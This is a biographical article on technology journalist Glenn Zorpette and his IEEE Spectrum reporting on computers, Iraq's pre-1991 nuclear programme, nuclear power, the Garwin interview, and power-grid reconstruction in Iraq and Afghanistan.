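# Glenn Zorpette: his career at IEEE Spectrum and his writing on technology and AI

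## Training and career at IEEE Spectrum

Glenn Zorpette is an American technology journalist who trained as an electrical engineer. He has written for and edited *IEEE Spectrum*, the general magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), for most of the time since 1984. His subjects include computers, power grids and nuclear weapons. In 2008 he wrote a sceptical introduction to a special report on the singularity, a predicted point at which machines smarter than people build still smarter ones and change becomes too fast to foresee.

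Zorpette holds a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from Brown University, according to IEEE's undated speaker biography, *Glenn Zorpette*. Many of his readers have a similar degree, which affects how much technical knowledge he can assume.

### The magazine and its owner

The IEEE is a professional society with more than 400,000 members. It runs research conferences, publishes engineering journals and sets technical standards, and IEEE Spectrum calls Ethernet and Wi-Fi the most famous of those standards. The society's origins go back to 1884, and it took its present form in 1963, when the American Institute of Electrical Engineers merged with the Institute of Radio Engineers. The magazine began publication in January 1964, and membership includes a subscription.

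IEEE calls *Spectrum*'s coverage explanatory rather than archival. Professional journalists and specialists write about new developments, so a power engineer can read the magazine to learn what is happening in chip design. Original research goes to the peer-reviewed journals of the IEEE's technical societies.

This makes *Spectrum* an unusual publication. A newspaper has to write for readers who may not know what a transformer does, and it rarely has the space to explain it properly. A trade title can assume that knowledge, but it usually covers only one industry and depends on advertising from the companies it writes about. *Spectrum* takes advertising too, but the membership guarantees it a readership, and those readers will immediately notice a wrong unit or an incorrectly described circuit.

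*Spectrum*'s independence is an obvious concern because its owner is a society of engineers, many of whom work for the utilities, manufacturers and government agencies that the magazine reports on. In its early years, the magazine also covered the IEEE's own governance, a task poorly suited to a detached reporter. According to the IEEE, the magazine's editors handed that task to a separate publication, *The Institute*, in the 1970s and kept the technology journalism. *Spectrum* has since won several Jesse H. Neal Awards, the main American prizes for the business press, and a National Magazine Award. These awards don't prove that the magazine is independent, but outside juries gave them, so they are better evidence than a publisher's description of its own standards.

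*Remember the reader* (Zorpette, 2014) is about Donald Christiansen, the editor in chief of *IEEE Spectrum* when Zorpette's first articles appeared, and how the magazine developed. It describes a staff meeting in the summer of 1963 at *Electronic Design*, an established trade magazine. The staff feared that the IEEE's new magazine would take away readers and advertisers. An editor who attended told Zorpette that they stopped worrying when they learned that nobody with publishing experience would run it.

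*Electronic Design* was relieved because the IEEE, which had plenty of people who understood electronics, had not yet hired someone who also knew how to make a magazine. The column's title is the rule that Zorpette connects with Christiansen: remember the reader. That is harder than it sounds at a magazine like *Spectrum*, where an expert writing for other engineers easily slips into writing for the twenty people in his own specialty. Zorpette wrote about Christiansen again in December 2024, in a tribute that credited the former editor with leaving "an indelible mark" on the magazine.

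### The first decade, 1984 to 1995

The best guide to what Zorpette wrote is a set of bibliographies by Nelson Beebe, of the University of Utah's mathematics department, who indexes the magazine by decade. *A Complete Bibliography of Publications in IEEE Spectrum (1980–1989)* (Beebe, 2020) dates Zorpette's first article, on advanced batteries that would let power companies store electricity when demand was low and release it when demand peaked, to October 1984. In November he published two pieces on university courses in electrical and computer engineering.

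He spent much of the next year writing about computers. "Computers that are 'never' down", a nine-page article from April 1985, covered fault-tolerant machines. Such computers usually have duplicates of their critical parts, so that when a processor or a power supply fails, another takes over. The quotation marks around "never" suggest some caution on his part, since duplication makes failures less frequent but doesn't eliminate them.

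"The beauty of 32 bits" appeared in September 1985. A processor's width in bits determines how large a number it can handle in one step and, in most designs, how much memory it can reach directly. Sixteen bits can label 65,536 memory locations, and 32 can label about 4.3 billion. The article's subtitle described 32 bits as a "near-optimum" width for designers of microprocessor-based systems. That assessment held up well, as personal computers stayed with 32 bits for roughly two decades before most of them moved to 64.

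Zorpette wrote a third piece that year with his colleague Paul Wallich, for the November issue. It included a warning that hopes of a technological bonanza "might have been inflated", but also described new openings for entrepreneurs. Within about a year of his first byline, Zorpette was already in the habit of tempering other people's forecasts.

The yearly reviews gave him more practice at this. Each January *Spectrum* surveyed the state of technology field by field, and Zorpette wrote or co-wrote the survey of large computers every year from 1986 to 1993. The 1986 survey reported that microprocessors were approaching the power of mainframes, the big central machines used by banks and government departments. The 1987 survey reported that makers of minicomputers, the next size down, were merging to survive. It also described the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of simple processors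 working in parallel, as "an AI supercomputer". By 1992 the survey's heading had changed from "minis and mainframes" to "large computers", and that September Zorpette wrote a feature on parallelism in supercomputers.

He wrote about many subjects besides computing. In November 1986 he covered wind shear, then the largest single cause of air crashes in the United States, and in March 1988 he described a visit to Aquarius, an underwater habitat. He also wrote about fractals and pay phones. Two pieces from late 1988, on waste and fraud in government programmes and on whether military testing worked, are relevant to the worry about independence, since many IEEE members worked in the defence industry.

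In September 1987 Zorpette wrote in *IEEE Spectrum* about Colossus, the vacuum-tube computer that British intelligence used to read secret German military messages. He returned to cryptography in the summer of 1994 with an article in *Invention & Technology* on Edward Hebern, an American inventor whose cipher machines served the US military but never earned him a living. Zorpette was then a senior associate editor of *IEEE Spectrum*, according to the article's contributor note.

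### Scientific American and the return

*A Complete Bibliography of Publications in IEEE Spectrum (1990–1999)* (Beebe, 2021) lists a short piece by Zorpette on radio astronomy in February 1995 and then only one more item, a set of book reviews in October 1997. His byline does not appear in the magazine again until September 2001.

Zorpette was at *Scientific American* for at least part of the gap in his time at *Spectrum*. He is listed as an editor on the masthead beside *Who and What We Lost*, an editorial by John Rennie, the editor in chief. *Who and What We Lost* mourns the AIDS researcher Jonathan Mann and others who died when Swissair Flight 111 crashed in September 1998, which puts the issue late in that year. The masthead also lists Wallich as a contributing editor and Gary Stix, who had written about nuclear waste with Zorpette for *Spectrum* in 1990, as an associate editor. The exact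 dates of Zorpette's stay are uncertain, and the gap at *Spectrum* gives only the earliest and latest possible dates.

His return is easier to follow because Beebe (2020), in *A Complete Bibliography of Publications in IEEE Spectrum (2000–2009)*, lists him in September 2001 as the first of nine names on the news pages, and in October as the author of "A new world of terror". Fourteen items appeared under his name by the end of 2002, including a report on efforts to build a transistor that uses the spin of electrons and a feature on the revival in digital clocks of nixie tubes, the glowing numerals of old instruments.

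### From reporter to editor

Counted by decade, the items with Zorpette as sole or first author seem to tell a simple story of decline. There are 36 in the 1980s, 34 in the 1990s, 27 in the 2000s, 18 in the 2010s and 15 from 2020 to August 2025. The natural reading is that he slowly gave up reporting for editing. But decades are a poor way to cut up this career, because the *Scientific American* years fall across two of them. Here are the same 130 items, grouped by where the breaks actually come:

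| Period | Items | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 1984 to February 1995 | 69 | 6.6 |
| March 1995 to August 2001 | 1 | 0.2 |
| September 2001 to December 2002 | 14 | 10.5 |
| January 2003 to December 2021 | 32 | 1.7 |
| January 2022 to August 2025 | 14 | 3.8 |

Zorpette came back in 2001 writing faster than ever, but his output dropped sharply after 2002, stayed low for nineteen years and then picked up again. A change of duties around 2003 would explain the drop, as would other things. A bibliography of bylines doesn't show the work an editor does on other people's articles.

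The numbers are also less precise than they look. The index does not list under his name his 2008 essay on the singularity or his February 2007 profile of an engineer who runs monitoring networks on the Soufrière volcano (Zorpette, 2007). The count also excludes at least eight items that list another writer first. It gives every item equal weight, whether it is a one-page column or one of his fourteen-page reports on rebuilding the electricity supply in Iraq (2006) and Afghanistan (2011).

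The kind of writing he did is probably better evidence than the amount. Eight of the 18 items from the 2010s are opinion columns for the magazine's "Spectral Lines" page, seven of them from 2014, the magazine's fiftieth year. Another five are product reviews, mostly of audio equipment. This looks like the work of a senior editor who writes editorials when the page needs one and reviews earphones because he likes them. The Afghanistan report shows that he was still reporting in the field.

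His known job titles are consistent with this, but they leave a long period unaccounted for. The masthead in IEEE Spectrum's March 2016 issue, on the same page as *Hitting the Slopes-Literally* (2016), lists him as executive editor, directly below the editor in chief, Susan Hassler. It is unclear when he took the post. The drop in his bylines after 2002 is only weak evidence for an early date.

In 2013 the IEEE made Zorpette a Fellow, its highest grade of membership, for his contributions to professional communication in electrical and electronic technology. The society limits new Fellows each year to 0.1 percent of its voting members, and most earn the grade through research or engineering. Because the IEEE publishes the magazine he edited, the award is better evidence of his standing within the profession than of the quality of his journalism.

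A copy of IEEE Spectrum's About page from 20 January 2022 lists Zorpette, formerly executive editor, as editorial director for content development. The June masthead gives him the same title (IEEE Spectrum, 2022), and by then Harry Goldstein was acting editor in chief. The March 2023 masthead lists Jean Kumagai as executive editor, while Zorpette still has the content development title (IEEE Spectrum, 2023).

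The change coincides with the late recovery in his output. Fourteen of his 15 items since 2020 date from January 2022 or later, although many are single-page columns or short interviews. His December 2022 feature on how the first transistor worked is longer.

He was still publishing in August 2025, when the magazine ran his interview with Bertrand Piccard, who plans to fly around the world in a hydrogen fuel-cell aircraft. The IEEE biography also lists him as editorial director for content development, but it is undated, so it doesn't establish whether he still held the job in 2026.

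## Reporting on nuclear power and nuclear weapons

Zorpette has written about both nuclear power and nuclear weapons. His most ambitious article, "How Iraq reverse-engineered the bomb", appeared in *IEEE Spectrum* in April 1992, fourteen months after the Gulf War. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept nuclear safeguards, which are inspections and accounting meant to show that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections, had been visiting Iraq's main nuclear site for years without discovering the secret work there.

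### The Iraq article

The hardest part of making a uranium bomb is usually enrichment, which means raising the share of a rare form of uranium. Iraq mainly used powerful magnets to do this, as the United States had in the Manhattan Project, its Second World War bomb programme.

The Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California summarized the article's findings in its *Iraqi Nuclear Abstracts*. Zorpette took his overall figures from David Kay, a former IAEA inspector who had led three teams into Iraq. Kay estimated that Iraq may have spent as much as $10 billion over a decade and employed 12,000 people. A plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, was to produce the weapons-grade uranium.

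The programme's origins went back to the 1960s, when the Soviet Union sold Iraq a research reactor. France sold it two more in the 1970s. In the 1980s Iraq bought about 450 tonnes of yellowcake, a concentrate of uranium ore, from Brazil, Portugal and Niger. It broke its treaty obligations by failing to report 27 tonnes of the Brazilian yellowcake to the IAEA, and by secretly separating a little plutonium, the other main bomb material, from fuel used in the Soviet reactor.

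Zorpette found that Iraq reverse-engineered its magnetic enrichment method from open publications. Its second enrichment programme, based on centrifuges, relied mostly on parts, materials and equipment bought in secret. Much of Iraq's enrichment equipment came from European and American companies. In the late 1980s, Iraq also hired two German engineers to sort out problems with its experimental centrifuges.

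Zorpette's sources included one of those engineers, Bruno Stemmler; Maurizio Zifferero, who headed the IAEA's team on Iraq; and Zifferero's deputy, Dimitri Perricos, who called the magnetic programme a "living dinosaur". John Googin, a veteran of the Manhattan Project, had identified some of the Iraqi equipment as part of the magnetic programme. These people were well placed to describe what Iraq had built, since they had examined the evidence or, in Stemmler's case, worked on the machines, but they were less reliable on how long Iraq would have needed to finish.

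Zorpette reported conflicting figures from Kay and Zifferero. Kay thought that Iraq had been 12 to 18 months from a crude bomb, while Zifferero thought it had been 24 to 40 months away. Zifferero said that Iraq had enriched half a kilogram of uranium to 4 percent, but Kay argued that some samples had reached 20 to 30 percent.

He was right to do so, because Kay's estimate was already changing. Early in 1992 David Albright and Mark Hibbs wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Kay had at first implied a bomb within two months, assuming a regular supply of enriched uranium, and had later raised the figure to 12 to 18 months. In July Kay published *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* with Jay Davis, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory who had served on two of the inspection teams. They estimated that Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from having enough material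 for a bomb, an earlier stage than having the bomb itself.

The same article helps explain why the estimates differed so much. Tarmiya's main building had room for 70 separating machines, but only eight were operating when the war began, and engineers were still improving them. Davis and Kay admired the quality of the work but did not know whether Iraq could have brought all 70 up to the intended performance. Any estimated date for an Iraqi bomb therefore depended on a guess about how well the unfinished factory would have run. Levinger, Davis and colleagues (1993) continued the argument the following February in *How Close was Iraq to Having the Bomb?*, on the letters page of *Physics Today*.

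Zorpette reported that some evidence pointed to a hidden underground reactor capable of making plutonium, but nobody has ever found one. The idea was circulating widely that spring, and UN inspectors had searched a prison in Mosul for the reactor in February. By the summer, according to CNS, Albright and Hibbs were reporting that the IAEA had found no such reactor.

### How Iraq hid the programme

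Davis and Kay's account agrees with Zorpette's on most points, but it is only a partial check on his because Kay was a main source for both. Their figures differ from his, though. They put the cost at $5 billion to $10 billion and the workforce at 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, more than twice the total Kay gave Zorpette. Kay may have been counting different groups of people.

Davis and Kay added their own experience of the search. Tarmiya had no air defences or rings of fencing to attract attention, although the military had closed the whole surrounding area to outsiders. Iraq had also ordered large components from European foundries in a rough form that gave little hint of their purpose. During the war the allies thought that Tarmiya might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. An American plane diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets, and reconnaissance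 then showed hundreds of people removing equipment. The allies realized from this how important the site was, and they bombed it heavily.

The concealment went on after the ceasefire. Iraqi crews moved equipment and bulldozed rubble into buildings before inspectors could see them. In June 1991 a team arrived without notice at a military compound near Fallujah. The Iraqis refused to let the team in but allowed some members to climb a water tower, from which they saw about a hundred trucks leaving by the back. Other inspectors drove 30 kilometres around the site, caught up with the convoy and photographed it, and Iraqi security men shot at them. When the UN demanded to inspect the convoy, Iraq assembled a different one, and inspectors spent two days confirming that the missing equipment wasn't on it.

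Iraq then admitted to enriching uranium but still denied that it wanted a bomb. In September 1991 Kay led 45 specialists to Baghdad to look for the programme's records. They found design reports on the first day and personnel and procurement files on the second. Iraqi forces then held them in a car park for four days. The team brought out about 70,000 pages, including proof that Iraq had been designing a nuclear weapon.

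The safeguards missed all this mainly because they covered only the nuclear material that a country declared. An inspector could check the declared fuel at a reactor while engineers in another building on the same site worked on enrichment. The IAEA had the power to demand special inspections elsewhere but had never used it, and no treaty member had asked it to do so in Iraq. Its directors also had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies. The 27 tonnes of unreported yellowcake that Zorpette wrote about show the same weakness, because the system relied on countries to declare their own material.

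Intelligence agencies and independent experts made the same mistake as the IAEA. They had dismissed the magnetic method as obsolete without considering how much modern computers and electronics could improve it. No export control list covered the equipment for it, either. The failure over the centrifuge programme is harder to excuse, because many of the programme's materials and machines were subject to controls and Iraq had obtained them anyway. Davis and Kay thought politics may have helped, since the United States had favoured Iraq in its war with Iran.

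Iraq attributed the secrecy to Israel's 1981 bombing of its French-built reactor. Zifferero similarly told Zorpette that Iraq hid its facilities so that nobody would destroy them. This is plausible as a partial explanation, but the officials who gave Davis and Kay this account also insisted that Iraq had followed every rule until the raid, and Davis and Kay considered Iraq's real intentions for the reactor unknown.

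### The award and the 2002 analysis

In 1993 *IEEE Spectrum* won the National Magazine Award for Reporting, sponsored by the American Society of Magazine Editors, for this coverage. The *Los Angeles Times*, in *Publishing Plum Goes to Newsweek* (1993), described it as an investigation of how Iraq came "chillingly close to building an atomic bomb". The winning entry combined Zorpette's work on Iraq with an article by his colleague John A. Adam on halting the spread of nuclear weapons, so Zorpette deserves much of the credit, but not all of it. The newspaper's description fits Kay's estimate of twelve months better than Zifferero's estimate of forty.

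*Spectrum* published a new analysis of Iraq's programme in December 2002, when an American invasion looked likely. IEEE Spectrum (2002) announced it on 26 November, the day before UN inspectors resumed work in Iraq after a four-year absence. The announcement mentions the 1992 article and its award, but it names no author for the new piece and doesn't mention Zorpette, so there is no good reason to credit him with it.

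The analysis raised concerns about what Iraq had kept. A watchdog group said that the country had never surrendered two completed bomb designs, various weapon components or most of the documents from its centrifuge programme. Knowledge of the designs came from Iraqi defectors, which made it difficult to check. The analysis also raised the concern that Saddam Hussein might have been able to restart the programme after inspections ended in 1998.

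Events after the invasion of March 2003 partly supported the first concern. Mahdi Obeidi, who had run the centrifuge programme, handed over documents and parts that he had kept buried in his garden since the early 1990s. The second concern had much less support. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country for banned weapons, reported that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that it had found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart it.

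Kay was the survey group's first leader. In January 2004 he told the US Senate that almost everyone, himself included, had been wrong about Iraq's weapons. In 1992 he and Davis had written that Iraq would probably restart its nuclear programme "if left alone". That forecast was never fairly tested, because sanctions stayed in place until the invasion and Iraq was never really left alone. Zorpette's article covered what Iraq had done before 1991, and most of what it reported has proved accurate.

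### Evacuation, waste and accidents

Zorpette covered nuclear power plants before he wrote about Iraq. In July and November 1987 he wrote about Shoreham, a Long Island plant that its owner had finished for about $5 billion but could not open because of problems with evacuation planning. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, federal regulators wanted a workable evacuation plan for any new plant. Suffolk County, where Shoreham stood, decided that no plan could work on a long, crowded island and refused to take part in one.

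This made traffic as important a question as any about the reactor. Planners had to estimate how many people would leave, by which roads and how quickly. At Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania's governor had advised only pregnant women and small children near the plant to leave, but more than 100,000 people did. A plan that counted only people told to leave would badly underestimate the traffic. Shoreham's owner agreed in 1989 to give up the plant, which never went into commercial operation.

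Zorpette's July 1990 article with Gary Stix covered nuclear waste, which also involves both engineering and local politics. Spent fuel remains dangerous for many thousands of years, so burying it requires predicting how rock, water and metal will behave over a period longer than recorded history. In 1987, Congress decided to study only one burial site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and the state objected strongly.

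Zorpette returned to waste storage in "Canned heat", in November 2001, when the United States still had nowhere to bury its spent fuel. The more immediate problem was where to keep it in the meantime. Spent fuel keeps producing heat after it leaves the reactor, so operators first cool it in pools of water. After some years they can seal it in large steel and concrete casks and leave it outdoors at the plant. The casks can hold the fuel for decades, but they aren't permanent storage, and the planned repository at Yucca Mountain never opened.

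Leftover heat also damaged the reactors in both accidents named in the title of his March 2014 column, "From Three Mile Island to Fukushima Daiichi". The reactors had shut down as designed but were not cooled sufficiently afterwards. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and the operators misunderstood what was happening. At Fukushima, in Japan, the 2011 tsunami knocked out the power that the cooling systems needed. Engineers have to guard against both operator confusion and flooding, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

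The choice of evacuation, waste and accidents as subjects is weak evidence of Zorpette's own opinion of nuclear power. An opponent might raise all three as objections, but they were also the industry's main problems during those years, and a supporter who wanted more reactors would have had to deal with them too.

### The Garwin interview

Zorpette returned to nuclear weapons in September 2024 with an interview with Richard Garwin, who had designed the first working hydrogen bomb at 23. The United States tested it in November 1952, with a yield of 10.4 megatons. Zorpette (2024) explains in *How the Designer of the First Hydrogen Bomb Got the Gig* that Garwin's role was largely unknown until 2001. That year *The New York Times* obtained a transcript in which the physicist Edward Teller, who had long pushed for such a bomb, credited Garwin with the design. Garwin later had a long career at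 IBM, advised American presidents from Eisenhower to Obama and worked for nuclear arms control.

Garwin was 96 when he spoke with Zorpette, and some of the best passages are his small memories. He had held nickel-plated plutonium and found it "warm, like a rabbit", but he had never seen a weapons test. When Zorpette suggested that Teller had "entrusted" Garwin with the design, Garwin objected that Teller had challenged him, without knowing whether anyone could do it. Zorpette kept the correction in the published version.

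He also asked about an old dispute over whether Teller deserved sole credit for the basic idea of the bomb or should share it with the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Garwin answered that it was "really all Edward Teller". This seems to conflict with his account earlier in the interview, in which Teller believed for years in a mistaken argument against the approach that eventually worked, and discovered the error only when he wrote down what he and Ulam had discussed. The published interview includes no follow-up question about the conflict. For the Iraq article, Zorpette had Zifferero's figures to compare with Kay's, but the interview offers only Garwin's memories of events more than seventy years earlier, and Garwin was a friend of several of the people involved.

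The interview was well timed, since Garwin died the following May (Bunn, 2025, *H-Bomb Creator Richard Garwin was a Giant in Science, Technology, and Policy*). For both the interview and the Iraq article, Zorpette asked people who had handled the equipment how things had happened, and he included their disagreements or corrections. His nuclear articles don't present a consistent view of nuclear power. A reader could accept everything he reported about Iraq and Garwin and still be for or against building another reactor.

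## Reporting on electric power, from American grids to Iraq and Afghanistan

Zorpette's reporting on electricity began with his first *IEEE Spectrum* article, about batteries for power companies, in October 1984. The following June he wrote about high-voltage direct current, a way of sending power over long distances. Twenty years later he went to Iraq, and then to Afghanistan, to find out why both countries were still short of electricity after billions of dollars of foreign aid.

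### Storing power and moving it

A grid has to produce electricity at almost exactly the moment people use it. Demand climbs during the day, peaks for a few hours and falls overnight, so a company without storage must own enough power stations for the highest peak and leave some of them idle most of the year. A battery reduces the need for those spare stations, but it loses some of the energy it stores. If it returns three-quarters of what goes in, power bought at 3 cents a unit ends up costing 4 cents, not counting the price of the battery. The ordinary lead-acid batteries of the 1980s were also heavy and wore out with repeated deep discharge, which explains the interest in more advanced ones.

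The 1985 article dealt with sending power over long distances. A wire loses energy as heat in proportion to the square of the current, so sending the same power at twice the voltage halves the current and cuts the loss to a quarter. Transformers change the voltage of alternating current cheaply, which is the main reason grids use it. But alternating current reverses direction many times a second, and on a long line, or even a fairly short undersea cable, much of the capacity goes into charging and discharging the line itself. Direct current avoids this but needs an expensive converter station at each end, so an overhead line usually has to run several hundred kilometres before the savings cover the cost.

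In both cases, the equipment is worth buying only if it suits the system around it. Zorpette complained that the people buying generators for Iraq had not checked this.

### "Re-engineering Iraq"

Zorpette visited several Iraqi construction sites in late 2005 and spoke to scores of people, including the electricity minister, Muhsin Shlash. He was already the magazine's executive editor, according to UPI's *Iraqi electrical restoration foundering* (2006), though exactly when he took that post remains uncertain. American government contractors generally barred their engineers from talking to reporters, so the engineers talked anonymously. They knew the work firsthand, but they also had a motive to blame the officials above them, and readers could not check who had said what.

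After three years of American support and a $6 billion programme, Iraq was about 4,000 megawatts short of the electricity it needed, according to *Re-engineering Iraq* (Zorpette, 2006). It was producing roughly the same amount, about half of demand. *Iraq Rebuild More Cash than Marshall Plan?* (2006), a post on the blog DefenseTech, quotes Zorpette's estimate that the wider reconstruction might eventually cost $100 billion. The Marshall Plan, which rebuilt much of Western Europe, cost about $90 billion in comparable dollars.

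He started with fuel. The Americans had bought combustion turbines, which are close relatives of jet engines and run on natural gas or good diesel, but the fuel Iraq could easily get was crude oil. Iraq's oil fields also produced natural gas, but they burned it off because they lacked the equipment to collect it. Zorpette reported that this gas could have generated 4,000 megawatts, equal to the whole shortage. The alternative was diesel trucked in from Turkey at $85 a barrel. Running all the new turbines on it would have taken 32 tanker-loads a day, or one every 45 minutes, on roads that insurgents were attacking.

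The argument for the turbines was that engineers could install them much faster than steam plants that burn heavy oil, and the occupation wanted electricity quickly. But at the Qudas power station north of Baghdad, four of the eight turbines, which had cost a third of a billion dollars, stood idle for lack of fuel, across the street from an oil field that was burning off gas. Econbrowser's *Iraq’s electricity challenges*, an economist's commentary on the article, cites Zorpette's figures that $33 million of work on the field would pay for itself in three months by replacing the Turkish diesel that the other four turbines used. The 2004 budget had set aside $300 million for collecting gas across the country, but nobody had spent it, and Zorpette found nobody who knew where it had gone.

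Others had noticed trouble at Qudas before Zorpette did. In June 2004, engineers there said that a conversion costing millions, meant to let two older turbines burn crude oil, had failed for lack of spare parts and maintenance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Power Plant Shines Light on High Hopes, Setbacks*. American officials replied that everything had worked fine. Zorpette showed that the same mistake had been made throughout the national programme.

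Sabotage made the fuel problem worse. Insurgents had made destroying electrical equipment central to their campaign. Pumps and refineries needed electricity and most power stations needed petroleum products, as MERIP's *Rewiring a State* (2013) explains, so damage to either supply could reduce the other. Iraqi operators had also lost some of their skill at running and maintaining the plants, and Zorpette's sources described bad decisions and poor administration from the beginning.

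The electricity ministry could not pay for repairs out of its own income. Households paid 0.07 US cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 1.5 to 5 cents in Iran, Jordan and Syria, so an average month's use of 1,374 kilowatt-hours cost about a dollar. Only about 65 percent of people who received bills paid them. At least a quarter of Iraqis had no working meter, and others bribed the meter reader or tapped the lines illegally. Writing in *The New York Times* in March 2006, Zorpette called for realistic prices. *How To Fix Iraq's Electricity Grid* (Gest, 2006) quotes his estimate that the ministry would have to charge at least 15 or 20 times as much to break even.

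Econbrowser accepted most of these facts but drew a different conclusion from them. Hundreds of Iraqis had set up diesel generators and were selling power to their neighbours, about 1,000 megawatts of it in and around Baghdad. Zorpette disliked these improvised and sometimes dangerous networks, but Econbrowser saw them as evidence that people would pay for reliable power, and that private owners with a right to sell it might succeed where the ministry had failed. Both views require customers to pay a realistic price, but they differ on whether a country in the middle of an insurgency should first repair its central grid or work around it.

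### The engineers in Baghdad

*Working in a War Zone*, a companion article published in IEEE Spectrum the next month, is partly career advice and draws on interviews with about 25 engineers in Baghdad, five of them born in Iraq. Contractors paid engineers $200,000 to $300,000 a year, usually tax-free, but at least a dozen engineers had died in three years. Many of those Zorpette interviewed said they wanted to use their skills to improve a bad situation. One Iraqi had studied in Britain on scholarships from the old monarchy, fled Saddam Hussein in 1982 and come back in 2003 because he felt he "had a debt to pay". Soon afterwards, rockets exploded eight rooms away from him while he was in the shower.

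Zorpette thought outsiders misunderstood the danger. The Green Zone, the fortified centre of Baghdad, had swimming pools, parties and belly-dancing classes, and engineers faced almost all of their risk on the roads outside it. A pair of engineers typically travelled in a convoy of three armoured vehicles with at least eight guards. Maintenance requires regular visits, and the need for this kind of protection on every visit partly explains the state of the power stations.

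### The Qudas audit and the quarrel over fuel

The best official check on the Iraq article is an audit by the US Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction (SIGIR), *Qudas Power Plant Turbine Restoration Project and Qudas Power Plant Expansion Project* (2007). It confirms that the four turbines had been out of use and that sporadic diesel deliveries had stopped two larger ones. Contractors finished restoring all six on 28 January 2006, just as Zorpette's article was coming out, so his description was accurate when he visited but out of date almost as soon as it was published.

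SIGIR's account of the gas money is less mysterious than Zorpette's. Officials cut electricity funding by more than $500 million in October 2005, moved the money elsewhere and cancelled any project to expand gas production at Qudas. Almost all of the funding was restored in February 2006. The missing $300 million that Zorpette described may have been part of the cut, although SIGIR doesn't say so. If it was, the cause was a change of priorities that nobody had explained to the people on site.

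The audit mostly doesn't contradict Zorpette, even though it contains no negative findings, because SIGIR was asking whether contractors had done what their contracts required. The audit's details support much of his engineering argument. Burning crude oil cut the output of a large turbine from 123 megawatts to 106, made major overhauls two to three times as frequent as with gas and forced a shutdown for washing every five to seven days. The plant manager was still not running an effective maintenance programme. SIGIR also gave reasons for burning crude despite these problems. The crude was next door, cost much less than imported diesel and was less exposed to attack than a long pipeline.

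Baghdad's electricity supply meanwhile got worse. *Limits of power*, an army account (Pellegrini, 2006), reports that in September 2006 the city had power for about four hours a day and that some residents suspected the Americans of withholding it.

Zorpette returned to Iraq in January 2008 and published an opinion article that March, which The Electricity Forum reproduces in *Iraq still plagued by outages*. He still blamed the Americans for not planning the fuel supply, but now held the Iraqi government more responsible. The oil ministry earned its money from exports, which provided about 95 percent of the state's income, and refused to spend on projects that only helped the electricity ministry. At Qudas, consultants from the engineering firm Fluor estimated that $50 million of work on the oil field would pay for itself in about a month. Fluor's joint venture had held the contract to restore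 the Qudas turbines, so its estimate needs some caution, but even a one-year payback would have been excellent.

Zorpette believed that the prime minister could settle the quarrel quickly if he wanted to. But Zorpette's own figures suggest that ending the fuel shortage would have closed less than a quarter of the gap between supply and demand. Peak output was about 4,500 megawatts, lack of fuel kept another 1,500 out of use, and summer demand would reach at least 11,000. The low prices he had criticized in 2006 also help to explain the oil ministry's attitude, since a barrel burned at home earned almost nothing.

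Pipes (2008), in *Must US Taxpayers Pay for Iraqi Electricity?*, quoted the article to argue that Americans should never have taken on the job, whereas Zorpette wanted them to do it better. His emphasis on fuel is still relevant. Iraq now has about 21,000 megawatts of available turbine capacity, but only about 45 percent of the units run on natural gas, and AUIS's *Iraq's Electricity Sector Caught in a Perfect Storm* describes the 2026 crisis as one of fuel security, efficiency and governance.

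### "Re-engineering Afghanistan"

Zorpette spent three weeks in Afghanistan in March and April 2011, and his article appeared that October. He had access to senior officials and confidential documents, according to IEEE Spectrum's announcement, *Re-engineering Afghanistan*. He concluded that the US Agency for International Development (USAID) was directly or indirectly responsible for a disproportionate share of the failures, and that hundreds of millions of dollars had been wasted. The only substation within the city limits of Kandahar, the main city of the south, was a "creaky relic from the 1970s", according to a passage quoted in Greenbang's *In Afghanistan, energy efforts are 'opportunity squandered'*.

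In July, Zorpette (2011) had already published *Struggling for Power in Afghanistan*, an opinion article in *The New York Times* that urged the government to take electrical projects away from USAID and give them to the US Army Corps of Engineers. A State Department official emailed the article to Cheryl Mills, Hillary Clinton's chief of staff, the day after it appeared.

His main example was a 105-megawatt diesel plant at Tarakhil, outside Kabul, which took nearly three years to build and then sat mostly idle. It cost more than $300 million, of which USAID's inspector general attributed nearly $40 million to delays and contracting problems. CorpWatch's *Struggling for Power in Afghanistan* puts the cost of its power at about 40 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 6 cents for imports from neighbouring countries. CorpWatch's *Black & Veatch* had reported earlier that two transmission lines, from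 Uzbekistan and Tajikistan, would bring Kabul 300 megawatts each for a combined $63 million. The lines left Kabul dependent on its neighbours, which was the best argument for having its own plant, but the plant was an expensive way to reduce that dependence.

The case for the Corps relied largely on a comparison of two projects at an industrial park near Kandahar. USAID had set out in 2005 to install 6.6 megawatts of diesel generators there and still hadn't finished. The Corps ordered a 10-megawatt plant for the same site in July 2010 and had it fully working by 2 December.

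The comparison is striking, but it is mainly about speed. The Corps's plant also burned diesel. The U.S. Army's *USACE's 249th Prime Power Battalion lights up Kandahar* (2011) describes two such 10-megawatt plants, apparently at $40 million each, which would make them more expensive per megawatt than Tarakhil. Zorpette had also toured the site with American military engineers, who were unlikely to criticize the Corps.

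Within two days, the Center for Global Development's *The Real Trouble with USAID's Stalled Power Project in Afghanistan* (2011) replied that Zorpette was right about the trouble but had proposed the wrong solution, because the underlying problem was political pressure. Zorpette had himself described how the State Department wanted visible progress before American troops left and President Karzai wanted control of the money, but he thought the Corps would be less exposed to this pressure.

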